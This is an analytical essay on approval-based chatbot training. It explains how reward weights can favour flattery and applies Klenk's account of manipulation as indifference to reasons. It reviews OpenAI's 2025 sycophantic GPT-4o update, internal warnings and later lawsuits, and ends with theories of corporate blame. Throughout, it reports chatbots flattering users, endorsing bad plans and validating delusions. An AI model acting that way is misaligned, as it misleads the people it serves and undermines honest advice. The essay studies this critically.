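# Are AI developers careless about users' reasons when they train chatbots on approval?

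## Approval training and the charge of indifference to reasons

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on approval. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer adjusts it with scores that favour the responses people rate highly, then compares new versions by how much users like them. The rationale is that people tend to like answers that help them. But people also like agreement and praise, and a model can learn to supply both. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or the users' interests support.

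One philosophical complaint about training chatbots on approval is that it makes them indifferent to users' reasons, meaning the considerations that count for or against doing or believing something. If the rent on a shop will exceed its takings, that is a reason not to sign the lease, whether or not the shopkeeper likes hearing it. A chatbot rewarded only for pleasing answers would mention the rent to people who like candour and omit it with people who don't. Some philosophers count this kind of influence as manipulation even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, because the person's reasons played no part in determining how the influence worked. A further charge is that the companies are themselves indifferent, since they chose approval as a target. Whether that charge is correct depends on what the training actually rewards and on what it takes for a company to be indifferent.

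### How approval enters training

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can extend a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further in two stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and adjusts the network until it tends to produce similar responses. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and the developer updates the network to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

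These scores are reward signals, and a developer normally combines several. OpenAI asks whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave), and also whether users like it. The company weights each signal and acknowledges that the choice of signals and weights shapes the model's behaviour. The update depends only on the combined score, so if two responses score equally well, one because it is correct and the other because it is charming, training makes both more likely by the same mechanism.

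Paid raters supply one kind of approval. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), by Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, summarises the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022. People rank several of the model's outputs, and the rankings train a reward model, a second network that predicts how a person would judge a response. The reward model then scores responses during reinforcement learning. A developer can instruct raters to value accuracy over charm, but raters cannot mark down what they fail to notice, and Klenk observes that people have a doubtful record of spotting manipulation.

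Users supply another kind of feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rater is now the person who asked, who knows more about the situation than any hired rater and also has feelings about the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which such feedback became a primary reward signal. Its developers trained a reward model to predict how likely users were to give a response a "Love" reaction. Across ten past model updates, the predicted rate correlated with the rate among live users at 0.95. Ten updates is a small sample, and the correlation shows only that the developers could predict what users would love, not whether those responses served them well. The developers concede that the score, used alone, would over-weight positive tone, and they pair it with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety.

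Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Companies usually consider it after training, when they compare finished models in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users to see how they respond. OpenAI runs a small A/B test on each candidate model that looks like an improvement and has been through its safety checks, comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results help the company decide which model to launch, but the test does not change the model itself. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

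Selecting among finished models is much less precise than training one, because the company picks from a handful of candidates, while reinforcement learning makes a great many small adjustments. Selection still favours whatever brings people back, and repeating it with each release gradually pushes models in that direction. Retention can also influence training indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a model trained on "Love" reactions, which its developers made a primary signal partly because they correlated with long-term retention. The model was not trained on retention directly.

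### What the weight does

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he means to leave his job and open a shop, and asks what it thinks of the plan. An honest response points out that the rent exceeds the likely takings. A flattering one praises his courage. Let the developer's primary signal, which tracks accuracy and helpfulness, give the honest response 1.0 and the flattering response 0.6, and let an approval signal give them 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The total reward is the primary score plus the approval score multiplied by a weight, w:

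Honest response: 1.0 + 0.4w

Flattering response: 0.6 + 0.9w

Flattery comes out ahead when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 1.0 + 0.4w, which simplifies to 0.5w > 0.4, or w > 0.8.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest response | Flattering response | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 | Honest |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Flattering |

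Moving from honesty to flattery loses 0.4 on the primary signal and gains 0.5 on approval. The weight on approval, w, determines whether the gain outweighs the loss. A developer can include approval in the reward, at a weight of 0.5 for instance, and still train the model towards the honest response in this case.

The figure of 0.8 applies only to this pair of responses. Suppose the man had asked about a poem he wrote, and the primary signal, whose scores are less certain for poetry, had given the honest response 0.9 and the flattering one 0.8. With the same approval scores, the flattering response would win at any weight above 0.2. Using a single weight for all prompts could therefore produce a model that is honest about rent but flatters users about their poems, and a developer who tested it mainly on factual questions would find few problems.

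The balance can also tip towards flattery while w stays the same. If other changes to training halve the influence of the primary signal, the totals become 0.5 + 0.4w and 0.3 + 0.9w, and the threshold drops to 0.4. A weight of 0.5, which was safe before, now favours flattery by 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI gave a roughly similar explanation for the sycophantic ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

Real training is messier than this. The model produces a great many different responses, reward models make errors, and developers find their weights by experiment, without solving any inequality. Developers still have to choose those weights, because the mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't determine how much accuracy to trade for approval, and users, who see one response at a time, have no say in it.

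### Klenk's indifference view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who has failed to persuade a woman by giving her reasons, and who might now try charm, exaggeration or guilt. People call such tactics manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. On one account manipulation is hidden influence, and on another the manipulator intends to trick the target into a mistake. Neither account fits approval training well, because people often know they are being flattered and warm to it anyway, and a developer can add a thumbs-up signal to the reward without wanting to trick anyone.

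Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose one means of influence over another. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect on a person through a means that was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to that person. The influence must have a goal, which rules out accidents such as the intimidating effect of a very tall man on the people around him. The influencer must also have picked the method without regard to whether it shows the target any reasons. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gives the thought a typical manipulator might have: I want you to do this, so I use this method, and I would have used it even if it did not reveal your reasons for doing it.

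Klenk's clearest human case comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician wins votes with rational arguments. She does not care whether the arguments are true. She uses them because she thinks they are the most promising way to win the election, and she would use slogans instead if she thought they would work better. Klenk holds that she manipulates her voters even while she gives them good reasons, because the quality of the reasons does not explain why she offers them.

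The politician's case shows that accurate answers from a chatbot do not settle the question. A model trained on approval alone might tell the shopkeeper about the rent if people like him tended to enjoy frankness. That answer would then have the same explanation as the politician's speeches.

A chatbot may have no intentions, so Klenk reads the "aim" of an influence as its function. YouTube's "watch next" feature, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and that function explains which video it offers, whatever its designers hoped. In early 2024, Klenk still treated generative AI tuned for effective influence as a possible future use. Reward signals built from users' reactions have since brought chatbots much closer to that use, though approval is a less blatant goal than a sale.

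Klenk argues in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* that an aim of maximising engagement displaces any aim of revealing reasons. This is persuasive for a system with a single target, but how well it fits a reward that mixes several signals depends on their weights. In the shopkeeper's case, the reward combines a primary signal with approval. When approval has a weight of 0.5, the honest response scores higher because of the primary signal, although approval alone would have favoured flattery. Something close to the aim of informing the man therefore explains that answer. At a weight of 1.0, the primary signal still contributes to the reward but no longer decides the outcome.

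Klenk suggests a rough test, which compares the actual output with what a system designed to reveal reasons would have produced and treats a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. If the primary signal alone stands in for the reason-revealing system, the discrepancy appears exactly when w passes 0.8. However, Gorin's politician would pass this test, because the politician's arguments might be the same ones a sincere candidate would give. A match between the two outputs is therefore some evidence of concern for reasons, but far from proof.

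The view also implies that much ordinary selling is manipulative, because sellers seldom choose their methods to reveal the buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation in his sense need not be wrong all things considered. He is more troubled by the possibility that generative AI is necessarily manipulative, which would remove the distinction between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. So even a firm finding that approval-trained chatbots manipulate people in this sense would not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

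### Not caring and not taking care

Klenk at first described manipulation as "careless" influence. He changed the word to "indifferent" because, he explains, readers kept picturing someone lazy, while the typical manipulator plans in detail. Shakespeare's Iago is the model. He plots cleverly to convince Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, but takes no trouble over whether Othello can see any real reason to believe it. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) calls Iago's fault a kind of negligence, which adds to the confusion because lawyers use that word for something else. The idea itself did not change. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, he had already specified that by carelessness he meant "utter disregard" for even trying to reveal reasons, not sloppiness.

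"Careless" can mean either not caring about people or not taking care in what one does, and a developer can have one fault without the other. One developer's staff might worry sincerely about users and still ship an update that nobody tested for flattery. Another developer might measure precisely how much flattery raises retention, and launch the update because of the result. How thoroughly a company tests its updates is therefore weak evidence of whether it cares about users.

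Lawyers and moral philosophers also grade fault by what a person aimed at or knew. Someone intends a result when it is her goal or a means to it. She foresees it when she expects it only as a side effect of what she is doing. She is reckless about it when she goes ahead despite being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will happen. She is negligent when she fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not she noticed the risk.

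A developer who sets w at 1.0 could be in any of four positions on flattery. She may want the model to flatter because flattered users renew their subscriptions. She may want satisfied users and fully expect that the model will also flatter them. She may think only that flattery could well happen, and launch anyway with no good reason for running the risk. Or she may never have thought to check, though any competent colleague would have. The shopkeeper gets the same praise in every case, so nobody can tell from the model's behaviour how seriously the developer is at fault. That takes evidence about what she knew and what she was trying to do.

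Indifference does not correspond to any single grade of fault. A reckless developer may regret the risk she takes. A negligent one may have failed to look for risks because she did not care what she would find, or because she was busy.

The indifference might belong to the model, its engineers or the company. The model's praise of the shopkeeper has a function that does not include revealing his reasons, but a neural network may have no attitudes that anyone could sensibly resent. The engineers who set the weight have attitudes, but each of them may care a good deal about users. Some philosophers also treat a company as a group agent, with beliefs, aims and decisions distinct from those of its members. On that view, the company could be indifferent even if most of its staff were not.

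In Klenk's examples, the manipulation may lie with people or with the systems they use. In one, a person runs an automated A/B test on a website, and the software automatically installs the winning design, which turns out to contain a manipulative trick. Klenk attributes the indifference to the person, who wanted a design that worked and never asked how it worked. He also discusses a recommender system built to hold attention, and writes that people use it manipulatively and that the system itself may function manipulatively. A company that trains on approval resembles the person running the test in that it chose the measure of success. But a developer that reads its own evaluations, employs expert testers and sets the weights by hand has many more chances to find out what the winning model does.

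## What developers knew when they chose their training signals

Whether a company knowingly ran a risk depends on what its staff knew when they chose their reward signals. OpenAI is the easiest developer to examine, because it published an account of its best-known sycophancy failure and dozens of its current and former employees have talked to reporters. The company's admissions are strong evidence of facts that embarrass it, but weaker evidence of its motives. Anonymous employees can supply what the company left out, but outsiders can't check their memories. State governments have since filed court complaints, whose claims are allegations until proven.

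### Warnings from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside companies could already build products on OpenAI's language model. One such product was Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some of whom remembered the arguments that Replika caused. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI.

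Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then debated AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

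Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She spoke on the record about a debate she had taken part in, so her statement is good evidence that some staff foresaw harm. It is weaker evidence about the people who chose ChatGPT's reward signals five years later. The debate was about Replika, another company's app, and nobody has shown that those people knew of the debate or thought it applied to their work.

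In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, warned of a danger closer to approval training, "sycophant models" that single-mindedly pursue human approval. Her warning was theoretical, but by 2022 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Researchers can run such a test by asking a model the same question several times, attaching a different opinion each time, and counting how often the answer changes to match. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, summarises several studies in which models agreed with users' stated opinions on politics and philosophy, and even with false mathematical statements.

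In 2023, Anthropic researchers assembled 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains, and tested how preference models, which can serve as reward models, scored different responses to people who held them. Well-written responses that affirmed the misconception sometimes scored higher than accurate corrections. Georgetown Law says in one place that this happened "often" and in another that it happened "a non-negligible fraction of the time", a difference that matters for estimating the size of the risk. Even if the weaker description is the accurate one, the study gave developers evidence that the fault could lie in the reward signal as well as in the model.

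In 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, the Bing chatbot made threatening comments in long conversations and declared its love to a Times columnist. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode started another conversation inside OpenAI about how misaligned models, which don't behave as people want, might manipulate people.

### How approval gained weight at OpenAI

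Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the chatbot. He recalled that the decision was controversial because the company had until then cared whether researchers' demonstrations were impressive, and some colleagues asked why it would matter if people used the chatbot. The reporters write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

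OpenAI also used users' preferences in training itself. It released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model, in May 2024. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprint of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Engineers then trained a reward model on those choices, according to one person who worked on GPT-4o.

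The results should have made the engineers curious about what they were rewarding. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that they had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The method also increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, an increase that one of the people who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers could infer from this gap that users were responding to something other than scientific ability, though not necessarily to flattery, since people may also prefer an answer because it is clearer or quicker to read.

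Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, people who worked on it told the Journal, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o had done so well with users. Of all the reported warnings, these are the most relevant to what OpenAI knew about its training signals, because they were about the signals themselves rather than companionship or chatbots in general. Low's reprint of the report does not say when the warnings were given or who heard them, so they may have reached senior executives or only a few engineers.

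In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied users' emotional well-being. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. They were interested in a new, more humanlike voice mode, but voice made no difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made people worse off, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more, but either way heavy use was a poor sign that a user was doing well.

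OpenAI had meanwhile made a rule against sycophancy. Its Model Spec instructs the assistant "to help the user, not flatter them", in a passage that Fortune quoted during the April 2025 controversy. The facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question. When users ask for a critique of an idea or their work, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" instead of just praising it. Under this rule, ChatGPT should have told the man with the shop about his rent. The rule shows that OpenAI had identified the fault and did not want it, which counts in the company's favour in judging its intentions, but it also means the company could not later claim that nobody had thought of sycophancy.

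Other decisions from early 2025 are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January in which OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. Georgetown Law notes that on 15 April OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the list of risks it assesses before releasing a model. That was ten days before the update that went wrong, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two decisions were connected.

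In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several lieutenants to look into the messages. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Executives therefore knew about the odd behaviour a month before the April launch, but had little way to find out how common it was.

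### The April 2025 launch

The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and more user feedback. OpenAI added the feedback as an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment published on 2 May, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

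Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and staff narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed the preference, saying that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The claim about daily return comes only from the four employees.

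HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge whether it responds as it should, partly to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. Some thought HH felt slightly off.

There was no formal test to confirm or dispel their doubts. OpenAI admits that its launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. A model could score well on all these tests even if it endorsed an ordinary user's bad plan.

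OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to launch the update, which had good evaluations and A/B results, or withhold it because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well. In the same account, the company calls this "the wrong call" and accepts that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them excessively. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each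 conversation. It started a full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users, Fortune reported.

OpenAI's staff gave more than one public explanation. Georgetown Law quotes two employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the system message that the update launched with. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Jang's explanation agrees with the company's later assessment and with its teams' conclusion that week that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

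### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about whether anyone pointed out sycophancy in GPT-4o before the launch. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk "for a while", but that the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, since some were more worried about changes in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

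OpenAI's version comes from an internal review that it wrote under criticism from users and journalists and published a week after the launch. The company could consult every message and test record but released none of them. The newspaper relied on employees who spoke about half a year later and whom the reporters do not name. The reporters neither date the channel nor quote from it. Members of a team that had doubts would also look better if their warning had been explicit.

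Both accounts could be true. A Slack channel is informal, and OpenAI may mean only that no tester recorded sycophancy as a finding. Some people would also call over-the-top validation a problem of tone rather than sycophancy. But if messages in the channel mentioned HH by name and reached whoever approved the launch, OpenAI's description was misleading, because those people would have known the specific fault, not just that somebody felt uneasy. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed what was still unknown, including who had authorised the launch and what internal messages sent before it showed about sycophancy.

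Later retellings have overstated the newspaper's account. The Decoder writes that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. The reporters wrote that the team said HH felt off and that performance metrics then won out. On that wording, managers may have trusted the metrics because they believed they measured quality.

OpenAI admits that it knew sycophancy was a risk in this model, had no launch test for it, heard doubts from its own experts, and released the model anyway because users approved of it. These admissions don't depend on the Slack channel.

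### The return to the March version

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. It publicly described this version as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

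The decision to restore GG matters more here than the launch, because OpenAI knew more when it made it. Before 25 April, OpenAI had a general worry and some vague doubts from testers. By the time it restored GG, users had shown it what sycophancy looked like, and its chief executive had publicly attributed the fault to more than one update. GG was milder than HH, and quickly returning to a version that had already run at scale was a sensible emergency measure. That defends the first days better than the months that followed, when GG remained the default.

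*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This plan kept satisfaction as a target but would measure it over a longer period. Flattery would lower such a score only if users later came to regret it.

OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. According to the Journal report that Low reprinted, the company declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and devoted more resources to the problem. OpenAI grades its internal emergencies yellow, orange and red, as Quartz explains.

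### Code Orange and code red

By October 2025 OpenAI knew much more about its users. In August it had released GPT-5, a less validating model, and acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Its safety team then analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. After that, executives could no longer treat vulnerable users as a few isolated cases. The figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused these problems, since many of its 800 million weekly users would be ill for other reasons.

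Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over growth in the same month. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told them he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They also report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The four employees had read the message, which makes the report stronger than one based on vague memories of a meeting.

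The target was a business goal, and nothing in the report shows that engineers turned it into a reward signal. A company can also attract daily users by making its product faster or more reliable. The message is awkward for OpenAI because Turley linked the safer model to a weak connection with users. Altman had said in a social media post that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI was letting customers choose friendlier personalities for ChatGPT. But that month Altman also said publicly that he did not think this was the last time the company would face such challenges with a model.

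In early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. He paused or delayed other projects, including advertising, so staff could improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with the matter. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later discussed it on stage and called such alerts a way of "forcing company focus", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*.

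The memo's instruction about training is less well documented. The Journal quotes Altman as asking for "better use of user signals" and adding that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that he did not say exactly which fixes to prioritise. The Journal's version is probably right, because it obtained the memo and quoted it directly, while Bloomberg relied on a paraphrase from people who had heard about it. Engineers could make better use of user signals by filtering out votes for flattery, without relying on the signals more heavily. But Altman's example was a popularity ranking, and users' votes on paired answers were the kind of data that had made GPT-4o popular.

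The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had mitigated the worst aspects of training on user signals and could now benefit from it. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said it balances feedback with expert review, multiple safety systems and extensive testing. Low's reprint includes these replies but not the weight given to feedback or any test results. Outsiders can therefore tell that OpenAI chose to rely on users' approval again after seeing it go wrong, but not how heavily it relied on that approval or how well the new safeguards worked.

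### Stated aims and court filings in 2026

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and she repeated its earlier argument for tracking whether they return. Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than long sessions, but counting them doesn't distinguish people who come back for sound advice from those who come back for praise.

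Some of OpenAI's changes in 2026 would tend to shorten conversations. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI set out to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing with GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model released in May asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. A company that wanted only to hold people's attention would have little reason to make these changes, unless users had come to find the phrasing and questions irritating. The May model also draws more on past chats, uploaded files and Gmail, if users have connected it. Some doctors and victims' advocates had already suggested that this kind of personalisation may have worsened some users' mental health problems.

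OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing dwindling traffic. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, cites people briefed on the decision who said that officials in internal meetings gave another reason. The officials said they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. If that is accurate, the company's public explanation omitted a reason that its officials thought important. Their remarks date from early 2026, so they don't show what officials knew when the model launched.

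OpenAI's decisions don't support conclusions about Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, even if they all compete for the same users. Such conclusions would need evidence about each company's own reward signals and the weights it chose. One other developer, the one that trained a model on "Love" reactions, has published its reasoning and acknowledged that the signal is biased towards a positive tone. The criticism of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, comes from the state of Kentucky, which sued the service's maker over its human-like design, among other things. Bloomberg's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

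The court filings against OpenAI contain serious allegations but so far little new about reward signals. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. It alleges that OpenAI replaced months of safety testing for the original GPT-4o with a one-week evaluation to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint also quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led the company's team on controlling highly capable AI. Leike wrote that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else" and that alignment and safety came third. The email is valuable evidence because a senior insider wrote it at the time, but Florida selected the passage and Leike was describing the company's general priorities.

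Florida's case on sycophancy relies at least partly on what OpenAI had already admitted. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites the company's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's overly supportive responses. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October 2026. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise compulsive use among minors and embedded "a trained tendency toward agreement", a phrase that RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes from the state attorney general's press release. This allegation about OpenAI's purpose goes further than anything the company has conceded. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the suits that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections.

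Internal documents may eventually show some of what developers knew. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for material on how it maintains engagement and encourages continued use, and the request also raised sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

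## The view that the company itself disregards its users' reasons

The charge of indifference is that OpenAI gave its users' reasons too little weight, and that this is a fault in the company itself, whatever its employees privately feel. What the staff knew does not settle the company's attitude towards its users, because a company can treat a danger it knows about as urgent or as minor.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson explained why attitudes matter to blame. If one man treads on another's hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or in contemptuous disregard, but the victim will resent the contempt in a way he would not resent the accident. Strawson concluded that people feel resentment in response to the ill will or indifference that others show them, which philosophers now call quality of will. On this account, a company could deserve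 blame without wanting to harm anyone, if it gave too little weight to its users' interests when it made decisions.

Strawson also described two ways a person can escape resentment. An excuse shows that he did not act from ill will or indifference, perhaps because he had not seen the hand or because someone pushed him. An exemption shows that others cannot reasonably demand regard from him, perhaps because he is a small child. A company that says it misread its data is offering an excuse. Philosophers who say that companies have no will, good or bad, are exempting them. If those philosophers are right, there is no point in searching OpenAI's conduct for signs of disregard.

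### How a company can have a view of its own

Perhaps "the company's attitude" is only shorthand for what most of its managers think. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, summarises the best-known argument against this, which comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose three executives must decide whether to launch an update. They agree that they should launch it only if users like it and if users' liking it shows that it helps them. (This example is invented.)

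| | Do users like it? | Does liking it show that it helps? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote directly on the launch, they reject it by two to one, even though a majority accepts each of the two premises that would justify it. The company's views are then inconsistent. If they vote on the premises and let the decision follow, the company is consistent but launches an update that two of its three executives oppose. List and Pettit argue that groups are under pressure to decide in the second way, because they have to stay consistent with their past decisions and credible to outsiders.

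The argument shows that a company's judgement can differ from its managers', but not that such a judgement could amount to good or ill will. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) try to show that it could, using the example of an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals called Acme.

Björnsson and Hess begin with the positions on matters of fact and the goals that guide Acme's behaviour. Acme holds, for example, that new products raise profits, and its goals include making money and protecting the environment. It makes plans on this basis and revises them when circumstances change. If protecting the environment became extremely expensive, it would not be surprising if Acme weakened that goal. Björnsson and Hess call these positions and goals the "rational equivalents" of beliefs and desires, because they play the same part in producing rational action. They don't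 need to claim that Acme has beliefs in every sense that a person does.

Next they argue that these commitments belong to Acme and not to its staff. When Acme's directors vote, they reason from what Acme is already committed to. A director who loves rivers may still vote to relax an environmental rule because she can see that profit ranks higher among Acme's goals, and employees will carry out the decision whether or not they agree with it. The directors' options also depend on choices lower down, so even a board of environmentalists could approve a harmful plan if their subordinates had already discarded the cleaner ones. OpenAI chose its April 2025 update through similar rounds of elimination. If a less flattering candidate had been eliminated early, whoever approved the launch might never have heard of it.

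The third step matters most for the charge against chatbot companies. Acme's commitments can include moral ones, such as treating customers with proper regard, and Acme can assign people to check whether it is living up to them. Björnsson and Hess infer that a company's actions can express "straightforward analogs to good or ill will", depending on its commitments.

Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme can be responsible for its actions even though its members control it. In their view, a person is responsible for her actions even though events in her brain control them, as long as those events generally follow her own commitments and reasoning. Likewise, Acme is responsible if what its members do generally follows Acme's commitments and reasoning. This argument assumes compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if prior causes determine what they do.

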